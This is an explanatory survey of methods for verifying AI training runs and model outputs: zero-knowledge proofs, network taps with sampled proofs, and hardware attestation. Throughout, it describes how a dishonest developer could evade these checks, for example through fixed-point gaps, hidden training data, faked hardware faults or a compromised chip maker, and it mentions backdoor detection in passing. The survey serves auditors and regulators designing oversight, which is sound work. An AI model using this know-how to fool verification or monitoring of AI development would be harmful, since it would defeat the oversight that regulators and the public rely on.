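A million-step run would give the verifier a million proofs to check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* avoids this with recursion, proving that other proofs are valid. In the toy run, the trainer could combine the proofs for steps 1 and 2 into one proof that the run goes from 0 to 0.92, and those for steps 3 and 4 into another that it goes from 0.92 to 1.0768. A final proof then shows that both are valid and that the second starts where the first ends. Combining a million proofs into one this way, in pairs, takes 20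 rounds.

Each proof must start from the state where the previous one ended. If a trainer secretly trained on (1, 5) after step 2, one proof would end at 0.92 and the next would start at 1.328, so the trainer could not join them. Liu and Sharma's system relies on a trusted program to rule out some changes between steps, but here the proof itself rules them out.

Sun and colleagues instead stack similar matrix multiplications from many layers and steps into one large array and prove them together, regardless of the order they ran in. The proof then grows much more slowly than the number of steps, but the trainer has to keep the values from all these steps until it makes the proof.

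### Training systems from 2023 to 2026

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the early progress. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system Kaizen did the same for VGG-11, an image classifier. By 2025, researchers were proving the fine-tuning of language models, with systems such as *zkLoRA*, now called VeriLoRA.

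| System | Training it covers | Proving time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zkDL (2023) | 8-layer network with 10 million parameters | under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 | about 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | LoRA on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | LoRA with texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 seconds |

These times come from different hardware, networks and security settings, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Xia and colleagues list the model size for Verifiable Fine-Tuning as not reported, which makes its speed especially hard to judge.

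Verifiable Fine-Tuning produces a final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. The trainer can also prove facts about the data, such as that no source exceeded a set quota. Checking is not always this fast. Xia and colleagues found that verifying a VeriLoRA proof took 14 to 31% as long as making it.

Proving a VeriLoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 122 seconds per proof, proving a million steps would take one GPU almost four years. A trainer could prove many steps in parallel on different GPUs, but the total cost would not fall. At the same ratio, proving a training run that cost $10 million would cost about $10 billion.

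### Certifying the finished model

The trainer can avoid having to prove millions of training steps by proving only a property of the finished model. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the trainer commits to the model's parameters. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's result on these texts without revealing the parameters.

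The amount of computation required does not depend on how long the training ran. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of one 512-token test, not a complete audit. Proving these operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

Proving how a model performs on a test does not prove how it was trained. Suppose the auditor of the toy model chooses the test example (3, 3). The trainer can prove that w = 1.0768 gives a loss of about 0.027, but the proof would be equally valid if the trainer had followed the true log, copied w from a rival or trained on forbidden data. Peng and colleagues call this verifiable testing, as distinct from verifiable training.

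Such a test can still provide evidence about the training data, because an unusually low loss on a passage is a statistical sign that the model memorized it. The proof only guarantees that the trainer reported the loss correctly.

### When fixed-point arithmetic matters

GPUs normally train models with floating-point numbers, whose decimal point moves so that they can represent both very large and very small values. Most proof systems instead use fixed-point numbers, whose decimal point stays in one place, because these are easy to convert to whole numbers. The proof may therefore certify a different computation from the one the GPU performed.

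If the proof system keeps only one decimal place, the toy run's four batches take the parameter from 0 to 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. The trainer can prove each of these steps, but the proof ends with the parameter at 1.1, while the released model has 1.0768.

There is no gap if the trainer uses the fixed-point calculation for the actual training and releases the result, though the model may be slightly worse. In the *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* experiments, fixed-point numbers and other approximations increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

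The gap is serious if the developer trains in floating point and makes a fixed-point version only for the proof. A dishonest developer could train the real model on forbidden data, then prove the training of a second model on permitted data. The verifier could compare the two models, but Jia and colleagues found that over a whole run, even honest versions can drift almost as far apart as independently trained models. A tolerance wide enough to allow for that drift might also let through a model trained on forbidden data.

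In a dispute over who made a particular file, the final commitment should match that file exactly. A fixed-point version may be enough to show that a training method works on the declared data, but it does not establish where the released model came from.

Two designs address the problem for inference (running a model). *Sable* (2026) offers bit-exact proofs, but they are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a model's secret weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is meant to work with ordinary floating-point calculations and certify that any error stays within a set tolerance.

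### From the end of training to a model in use

Even a perfect proof of training would not show which model is answering a customer's questions. FlashProve, a prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proves that a reply came from a committed model. Researchers at Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a two-phase method. The provider first publishes a commitment to a specific set of weights. For each request, it then proves that the committed model produced the reply, without revealing the weights.

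In the toy case, the certificate of training would end with a commitment to w = 1.0768. If a customer sends x = 5, the model outputs 5.384, and the provider proves that this is 5 times the committed number. A provider who instead used the model trained on the batches in reverse order, with w = 1.2764, would return 6.382 and could not make a valid proof. If the training proof and the output proof refer to the same commitment, together they link the declared data to the finished model and its output. The output proof alone would not reveal how the provider arrived at 1.0768.

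The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion take part in processing each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the following figures:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One-time commitment to the weights | about 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
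| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Verification | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

FlashProve takes about 0.009 seconds per token, which is much faster than earlier work. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, though on an older GPU. But FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens and does not cover gradients or optimizer updates, so its speed is little guide to how long a proof of training would take.

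The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge. It also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

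A proof that a reply came from the committed weights also does not show how much computation the model needed. *FlashProve-Next* cites earlier work on models whose architecture is public but whose weights are secret. The provider of such a model could set many weights to zero and run a nominally huge model with very little computation. A regulator therefore could not use the model's advertised size to work out how busy the provider's chips were.

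The FlashProve tests used a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. A certificate of training would normally end with a commitment to the uncompressed parameters, which would not match the commitment to the compressed ones. To link the two, the provider would also have to prove that it had compressed the parameters correctly.

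## A proposed scheme for the largest training runs: network observation and sampled proofs

In most of the schemes so far, the trainer produces all the commitments itself, so it could publish consistent commitments for one computation while its data center ran another. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prevent this with evidence that the trainer doesn't control. An auditor's device records the traffic between the machines during training, and the trainer must later prove that randomly chosen parts of the declared run would have produced exactly that traffic.

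The scheme is for the largest pretraining runs and exists only as a design. Its main example is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters.

### Commitments before and during the run

Before the first step, the trainer publishes a single hash:

C = H(H(spec) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(w₀))

R stands for a Merkle root, w₀ for the starting parameters, and spec for a machine-readable description of one complete training step. The spec lists every layer, the number format, the order of additions, the optimizer, the random seeds and the messages that machines exchange. The auditor sees only the spec's hash, so the model's design stays secret except for the number of layers and the approximate size.

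During training, the GPUs compute a Merkle root for each of six arrays in every layer: the layer's input and output, the three inputs to its attention calculation, and the result of that calculation. With 126 layers, this makes 756 roots per step. For a batch of 2,048 tokens, the arrays hold about 35 gigabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing them would take 0.3 to 0.45 seconds, which could overlap with a training step of about one second.

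The trainer links the roots in a hash chain, so a forger would have to invent the intermediate results of each step as well as the checkpoints.

### A device on the wires between machines

Large models are spread over many machines, which have to exchange intermediate results at every step. Suppose machine 1 holds a parameter u = 2 and sends ux to machine 2. Machine 2 holds w = 0.5, multiplies the message by w to get the output, and sends back the gradient that machine 1 needs. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The trainer uses the example (3, 5) but later claims to have used (2, 5):

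| | True example (3, 5) | False example (2, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message from machine 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Output | 3 | 2 |
| Message from machine 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| New u | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New w | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Both examples lead to the same new parameters, so a replay that compares only checkpoints would accept either one. But the messages differ, so a record of 6 and −1 exposes the false claim.

The auditor's device, a network tap, passively copies the traffic, removes the parts of each packet that vary for unrelated reasons, and hashes the rest into a Merkle tree. Nobody has to store the traffic, because training is exactly repeatable and the trainer can recreate the messages later. Storing it would be impractical anyway. Baker, Kulp and colleagues calculate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a tap carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in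 about ten seconds. They also consider tapping the connections of individual chips, which would reveal more, but these are about ten times faster and very hard to modify.

The tap uses SHA-256, which ordinary hardware computes quickly. The GPUs use another hash function, Poseidon, which is slower on ordinary chips but cuts the computation needed to check a Merkle proof inside a zero-knowledge proof by a factor of about 100.

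The trainer needs to trust that the tap won't leak secrets, and the auditor needs to trust that the trainer can't tamper with it. In the basic design, the tap's hashes depend on a secret key that the auditor doesn't have, so the auditor can't use them to test guesses about the traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open what happens if someone compromises the tap or if it secretly works in the trainer's favor.

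*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trust problem for a device at the boundary of a data center. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibers, so the trainer can check every hash that goes to the verifier but cannot change it. No processor has to be trusted by both sides. The device also rewrites packet headers and evens out timing, because a trainer could use either to smuggle out data. This can make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but the device does not monitor traffic between the machines inside. The paper leaves taps on that traffic to later work.

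Until suitable taps exist, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would accept programmable network cards that run signed software. Many clusters could use these cards sooner, but the cards offer weaker protection against tampering with the software or the supply chain.

### Saved parameters and a secret seed

The trainer also saves the parameters at every step and keeps the latest 100 snapshots. At two bytes per parameter, one snapshot of the 405B model is 810 gigabytes, and 100 are 81 terabytes. These figures exclude the optimizer state, which would at least triple the total if the optimizer is Adam.

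Before training, the auditor picks a random seed and publishes a commitment to it. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry of the hash chain, which freezes the log, and only then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the trainer has to prove. The trainer cannot predict this selection during training, and the commitment prevents the auditor from changing it after seeing the log.

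This order of events conflicts with the rolling store. At one second per step, 100 snapshots cover less than two minutes of training, so nearly all earlier snapshots are gone by the end of the run. Keeping every snapshot of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The trainer could instead keep occasional full checkpoints and repeat the training from the last one before the selected step. The trainer could also divide the run into short windows, each with its own seed, and complete the checks for each window before deleting its snapshots. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the windowed version would need a separate security analysis.

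If the trainer cannot produce a selected value, the auditor has to reject the run. If the auditor selected another value instead, a dishonest trainer could claim that any incriminating data were lost.

### One challenge from request to proof

Suppose the seed selects the step in the two-machine example and the calculation on machine 1.

1. The auditor asks for a proof that the committed example and parameter led to the committed result and to the message that the tap recorded.
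2. The trainer loads the saved parameter, u = 2, and repeats the calculation on its own GPUs to recover the intermediate values.
3. It gives these values to a public checking program that runs inside a zkVM. The program first confirms that the private spec matches the hash from before the run.
4. The program checks Merkle proofs that 3 belongs to the committed input and 2 to the committed parameters. It multiplies them and checks that the result, 6, belongs to the committed output.
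5. It works out where this number should appear in the message and checks that the message under the tap's Merkle root has a 6 there.
6. The zkVM produces a proof that all these checks succeeded, without revealing the numbers. The auditor verifies it and compares the Merkle roots it refers to with the published chain and the tap's record.

The GPUs repeat the calculation outside the proof, and the zkVM checks only selected results. One array in the 405B model has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 34 million. The auditor selects 4,605 of them. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing every false one is about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1% are false, the chance rises to 1%.

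Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the final proof to be about 200 kilobytes and to take milliseconds to verify on a laptop.

### Checking the GPU's own arithmetic

To avoid the gap between a fixed-point proof and the released model, the scheme checks arithmetic in the formats GPUs commonly use in training, which are 16-bit floating point for multiplication and 32-bit floating point for adding up the products.

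A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. For example, 6 is +1.5 × 2². A computer stores all three parts as whole numbers, so a proof system can work with them. The proof shows that the calculations follow the GPU's rules for multiplication, addition and rounding, in the order given in the spec. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. Functions of a single 16-bit number are easier because a table can list the correct output for each of the 65,536 possible inputs.

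The scheme checks a sample of individual entries in a matrix product because rounding rules out a faster check of the whole product. In whole-number arithmetic, a verifier can check C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. With rounding, the two sides can differ even when C is correct, so an honest trainer could fail the test. The scheme also needs a separate set of equations for each type of GPU, since chips differ in how they add and round.

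### What the three kinds of proof certify

The trainer makes the genesis proof once, before the run begins. After the trainer publishes its commitment, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer then runs one full training step on them, starting from w₀, and proves that it followed the spec. This connects the commitment to a real computation on the declared data.

It does not show where the starting parameters w₀ came from, so a trainer could still pass off previously trained parameters as freshly initialized ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a possible extension that would check the parameters' origin, but it is not ready.

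Step proofs cover the selected parts of the run. They also check that the output root of one layer is the input root of the next, and that each step's new parameters follow from the old ones. If 1% of steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 steps at random, the chance of missing every false step is about 4 in 100,000. But these checks would probably miss a false step if it were the only one.

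The third kind is the running attestation. The trainer commits to a limit before the run, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations, and each step proof shows that the running total is still below it. Other limits could exclude reinforcement learning or cap the share of training data that a public classifier flags. "Attestation" here does not mean a signed statement from hardware.

Exceeding a compute limit is easier to detect than a subtle change to the training. A larger model would have Merkle trees of a different shape. Extra steps would produce extra traffic, which the tap would count. A trainer who secretly used α times as much data as declared would be caught by Q checks of random inputs with probability

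1 − α⁻ᑫ

If a training run used twice the declared data, seven checks would have a 99% chance of detecting it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

### Two very different cost estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the total overhead at about 2 to 10% of the cost of training. Their estimates assume a run of the 405B model that costs $100 million:

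| Cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact repeatability | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a 7B model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing the arrays | 0.5–1.5% | estimate; a less optimized version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing 100 snapshots | under 0.1% | estimate |
| Making the proofs | about 0.33% | estimate |

This budget includes 10,000 checks of single operations at about $12 each, but only ten proofs of whole steps at about $14,000 each. The calculation with 1,000 selected steps assumes many more proofs of whole steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of 500 to 1,000 such proofs at $7 million to $14 million, which could double the total overhead.

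Baker and colleagues had earlier made a rough estimate that zero-knowledge proofs take about 500,000 times as much computation as the work they prove. They based it on inference, not training. One zkLLM proof with a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds, and they assumed that it covered a single token. An ordinary program produced 668 tokens per second on the same type of GPU, so the proof took about 536,000 times as long (803 × 668).

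But the 803-second proof covers a prompt of 2,048 tokens, as Xia and colleagues point out. Dividing by 2,048 gives a ratio of about 260. The true ratio for this task is probably higher, because GPUs process a prompt faster than they generate text.

The larger difference is how much each design proves. The estimate of 500,000 is the ratio of the work needed to prove a complete computation to the work needed to carry it out. The estimate of 2 to 10% spreads the work of a few proofs over an entire run, most of which the trainer never proves.

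Proving a whole training step in the new scheme would still occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours. If a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000 to carry out and $14,000 to prove, and proving all of them would cost $1.4 billion. These proving costs are probably too low, because they assume a batch of 2,048 tokens, while a $1,000 step on this model would process roughly 150 million.

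Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years.

### Training that the scheme leaves out

The tap captures only traffic between machines. A typical machine has eight GPUs, which exchange data over fast connections inside the machine. When they share the work of a single layer, no outside device captures the data they exchange, so the auditor has only the trainer's commitments for that part of the run.

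The scheme also covers only dense models, not mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion per token. The parts each token uses are selected during training, so the spec cannot list the calculations in advance. The trainer would have to commit to these selections at every step and prove that they were computed correctly.

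The scheme excludes reinforcement learning because the model generates some of its own training data. To extend the scheme to reinforcement learning, the trainer would have to commit to the random seeds and prove that the model produced the recorded answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers. The scheme also excludes runs spread over several data centers, partly because different parties may control the links between the centers.

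These exclusions probably apply to most of today's frontier training. The scheme currently covers neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning for mixture-of-experts models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call pretraining the largest single block of training compute, but they don't say how much of it goes to dense models. Outsiders cannot calculate the exact share because leading developers often keep their models' designs secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that all these cases need additions to the scheme rather than a new design.

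### The most serious open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, in the GPU's own number format. Nobody has done this for a complete language model. The first goal is to do it for a model with at least a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If proving backpropagation this way turns out to be impossible, the whole protocol would need a new design.

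Another problem is matching the bytes on the wire to the numbers in the model, which the auditor must do reliably to compare the tap's record with the trainer's commitments. NVIDIA's communication library arranges the data differently depending on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums that do not appear in any committed array. The trainer could use a modified library with a fixed layout, or NVIDIA could add such a mode.

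The third critical problem is that making training exactly repeatable slows it down. The backward pass of attention takes 23 to 82% longer when made repeatable, and the slowdown grows with the length of the training texts. The goal is to reduce the slowdown to below 5%.

Hardware faults could make an honest trainer look guilty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one unnoticed calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would then contain 100 to 1,000 errors. If each fell in a different step of a 100,000-step run, a check of 1,000 steps would include one to ten faulty steps on average. The trainer's replay would not match the log at those steps. A dishonest trainer could also pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

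*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, raises the same difficulty. It proposes that the parties agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or malice. The draft also relies on network taps and random samples, but its preferred check is to repeat the sampled work in a sealed facility with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup, in case they mature enough to become the better option.

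A co-author of the Peigné-Lefebvre design is continuing the theoretical work, starting with limits on pretraining compute. In the funding application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), the applicant thinks the most likely failure is that secure protocols cost too much and affordable ones are open to attack.

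## Hardware attestation: showing which program and which machine produced the record

Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation, partly because the verifier does not have to trust the machine that did the training. Remote attestation takes less computation but relies on trusting the machine. A chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the program loaded on it. This is mainly evidence of a record's origin, because it ties the record to a particular machine and program. With further assumptions, it also supports the claim that the recorded steps took place.

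Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the parties involved and what each one does. The IETF published their description, called the RATS architecture (for Remote Attestation Procedures), as information rather than as a standard. Applied to training, the roles look like this:

| Role | Task | Who might fill it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | produces the evidence | the trainer's server |
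| Verifier | checks the evidence | a regulator's technical staff |
| Relying party | acts on the result | the regulator |
| Endorser | vouches for the hardware | the chip maker |
| Reference value provider | supplies the expected measurements | the chip maker and the author of the training software |

One organization can fill several roles.

### An attestation step by step

NVIDIA's H100 GPU is a useful example because Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of how it works.

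1. **A key in the chip.** During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU, and only one security processor on the chip can use it. At startup, the GPU combines its built-in secret with hashes of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign reports.
2. **Measured boot.** A computer starts with a small program in read-only memory. This program hashes the next one before starting it, and that program does the same for the one after it. The chain can run from the firmware through the operating system to the training software. A program cannot change its own hash, because the previous program has already signed it or stored it safely.
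3. **A fresh number.** The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, and the machine must include it in its report. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes, this prevents the replay of an old report.
4. **A signed report.** The machine signs the nonce and the hashes. An H100 report has 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the firmware or configuration.
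5. **The maker's certificate.** A chain of five certificates links the signing key to NVIDIA. The verifier checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
6. **Comparison with expected values.** NVIDIA publishes the hashes of approved firmware and drivers. If one in the report differs, the GPU fails the check.

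The program in read-only memory runs first, so nothing measures it, and the verifier has to trust the maker's account of it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust.

### TPMs and trusted execution environments

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip found in most servers. It keeps hashes in a set of registers and signs them on request. Software can add a measurement m to a register r, but cannot simply overwrite the old value:

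r′ = H(r ‖ m)

This is the same construction as a hash chain. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM relies on other components to collect measurements and supply them to it. The training program runs on the computer's ordinary processors, where the TPM does not protect it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area in which a program runs. The processor prevents other software, including the host machine's operating system, from reading or changing what is inside. Intel's SGX protects part of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so existing training software can run without being rewritten. All three can sign reports on what they loaded.

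In the cloud, a TPM is often virtual, provided by the cloud company in place of a physical chip. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* distinguishes reports from Google's virtual TPM from those produced by the processor's own hardware. A verifier who accepts the virtual TPM's report has to trust Google as well as the chip maker. On machines with Intel TDX, customers can add their own measurements, such as hashes of a training program and its data, to one of the hardware registers.

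### What AI accelerators attest

An attestation from the GPU alone contains little about training. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the GPU's model, its driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched NVIDIA's reference values, and whether debugging was on. It does not list the training code, the data or the resulting parameters.

Evidence about these has to come from the CPU side. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that combines an Intel TDX report on the virtual machine with an NVIDIA report on the GPU. Data sent between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs, is encrypted. The GPU releases the session keys only after its attestation passes.

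Older GPUs have no such protection. For these, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the parameters, optimizer state and random numbers in a TEE on the CPU. An untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and the TEE checks them by replay, recomputing a random sample.

### The Future of Life Institute demonstration

In July 2024, the startup Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a demonstration, AICert. It uses a TPM to bind the inputs of a fine-tuning run to its outputs (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*).

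Suppose a trainer starts from a toy model with w = 0.92 and fine-tunes it on (1, 3) and (2, 2), which gives 1.0768. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the following procedure. AICert rents a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and starts it from a fixed software image. It then records hashes in the TPM's registers:

| Register | What AICert records | In the toy run |
| --- | --- | --- |
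| 0–13 | the software stack, at startup | the same for every run |
| 15 | the certificate of the AICert server | identifies the server |
| 14 | the inputs, before training | 0.92, both examples and the settings |
| 8 | the outputs, after training | 1.0768 |

Finally, AICert obtains a signed report of all the registers and turns it into a certificate for users.

Replay misses the forgery in which the trainer claims to have used the example (2, 2.88) instead of (1, 3). The certificate exposes it, provided the software trained on the data it hashed, because the false example does not match the hash in register 14.

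According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert's own software checks the startup measurements against known values, but users have to check registers 8, 14 and 15 themselves. For some inputs they compare SHA-1 hashes. Researchers have already produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest trainer could prepare such a pair in advance. The certificate also gives the amount of compute used, but this figure comes from the training software, not from a hardware measurement.

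Aguirre and Millet describe the method as an alternative to relying on a trusted third party, but Mithril Security lists the cloud provider as trusted and tells users they must also trust AICert's code, which is open for inspection. Aguirre and Millet also go too far when they write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. The certificate shows only that certain code ran on certain data, and somebody still has to examine both. Aguirre and Millet leave detecting poisoned data to future work.

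The demonstration covers only fine-tuning, needs publicly available data and had not had an outside audit when it was published.

### Atlas

A model usually passes through several stages, often at different companies. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system that links the attestations from every stage. The three researchers work at Intel, and their prototype uses Intel TDX.

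At each stage, an Atlas program hashes all inputs and outputs while the stage's own code runs inside a TEE. When the stage ends, the program uses a key generated in the TEE to sign a record of these hashes and the system that ran the stage. The record also contains the hash of each input's earlier record. A fine-tuning record that starts from w = 0.92 would therefore point to the record of the training that produced 0.92. A verifier could follow the chain back to w = 0 and would notice if the earlier record was missing.

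Atlas sends the signed records to a public log based on Sigstore's Rekor and assumes that the log's operator is honest.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The case studies involved fine-tuning BERT, a text classifier, and a model that ranks search results. Generating the records accounted for most of the extra time in the BERT case. Spoczynski and colleagues plan fuller measurements and leave training spread over several machines to future work. Companies are developing similar systems. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk for EQTY Lab, Morrison says the company's certificates take 10% of the compute, but does not say how the company measured this. Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, report a working pipeline that combines attestation with signed records of each stage.

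*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Atlas on two points. Atlas does not cover computation on the GPU, where nearly all of a large model's training takes place. It also hashes whole files, so someone who controls the disk could change the data after Atlas hashes it and before the training program reads it.

Their own system runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an attested H100. As the program reads each record, the system hashes it together with its position in the dataset, so the host cannot supply one record when the program requests another. The system multiplies these hashes modulo a large prime to get a single value for the whole dataset.

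The result does not depend on the order in which the program reads the records. This is convenient because training software usually shuffles its data. However, a verifier who needs the order would have to derive it from the seed, if the attested settings include one.

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in about 6.7 hours. Hashing the records as the program read them from disk added 24 minutes, or about 6%. When the whole dataset fit in protected memory, hashing it once at the start was enough and added only a few seconds. For fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the overhead was at most 2.3%. These figures exclude the overhead of running in TDX itself, and all the tests used a single GPU.

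### From a valid attestation to a true record

Suppose a training log comes with a valid attestation. To conclude that the log describes the run, a verifier has to accept four premises:

- the signing key is secret
- the measured program is the one that ran
- the program does what the trainer says it does
- the program's inputs were the declared ones

**The key is secret.** The chip's design and the maker's certificate support this premise. Anyone who obtained the key could sign a report about a program that never ran, and the same is true of the keys in Liu and Sharma's software attestor. Researchers with physical access have defeated some of these hardware protections. Gu and colleagues write that the threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs, which builds on those for Intel's and AMD's processors, covers an attacker who controls the host machine but excludes sophisticated physical attacks. They add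 that such attacks on modern GPUs are difficult and risk destroying the chip.

The exclusion is easier to accept when a customer rents a machine from a large cloud company than when the trainer owns the data center, because a trainer under suspicion could have months of unsupervised access to its own hardware. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can choose to trust only particular devices, such as those in physically secure locations. For training, this could mean accepting attestations only from sites where someone other than the trainer controls access.

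Measured boot is evidence of which program the machine loaded at startup, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes it harder to interfere with that program afterwards. But an attacker could still change what the program does by exploiting a flaw in it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) that such flaws are common in machine-learning software and that an ordinary attestation does not reveal when someone has exploited them.

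EVOLVE sends a program's memory writes through a monitor, except for writes to temporary local variables. If code outside the requested operation tries to change the output, the monitor marks the result as invalid. It also checks jumps to functions that the program chooses while running. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The tests covered small models answering requests, so the slowdown for training a large model on GPUs is unknown.

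A hash identifies a program exactly but doesn't show what the program does, so someone has to check that it does what the trainer says. A dishonest trainer could write a program that hashes (1, 3) and (2, 2), trains on them, and then also trains on (1, 5), an example hidden in its own code, and the attestation would still be valid. To rule this out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that compiling it produces a program with the attested hash. A commercial trainer may refuse to publish its code but could let an auditor inspect it.

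**The inputs were the declared ones.** Hashing each record as the program reads it supports this premise well, as long as the program is sound. The verifier must compare the hashes with those of a dataset that someone has examined, because a trainer could label a collection of pirated books as licensed text and the hashes would still be correct. The starting parameters raise the same problem unless an earlier attestation shows where they came from.

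Even if all four premises hold, the attestation covers only the run it describes, so it is not evidence of coverage.

### Trust in a few chip makers

NVIDIA makes the H100, certifies each chip's key and supplies the expected measurements. Intel's documentation describes two independent checking services, its own and NVIDIA's, but NVIDIA's compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's own reference values. If NVIDIA were dishonest or secretly compelled by a government, it could certify a fake device or approve firmware that misreports the GPU's state.

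Most of the relevant parts of the design are closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece it together from patents, public driver code and experiments. They scanned the GPU's control registers in its protected mode and found that 0.02% of the fields still returned nonzero values. They could not determine what these were for and asked NVIDIA to explain them. Census Labs, a security firm, found that the basic attestation process worked as expected, but that outsiders could not verify the firmware it depends on.

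These objections matter less when the chip maker has no stake in the dispute. That will often be the case when an author sues a trainer, and the maker's signature may then be better evidence than the trainer's own. The maker's hardware is also already on sale. But in a dispute between rival states, a chip maker based in one of them is not a neutral party.

States could instead rely on hardware with an open design, or design the hardware together. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states that did not trust the designer would have to check the design for backdoors, check that the finished chips match it, create the secret keys securely, and prevent the designer from abusing its power to sign firmware updates. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single technique protects chip production well enough. It proposes several layers of checks, with the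 strictest for the most critical chips, and suggests that neutral third parties could carry out verification.

The jointly designed part could be a separate security processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, rather than the AI chip itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that such a processor can be much slower than an AI chip. The lower speed requirement should make it easier to design and inspect.

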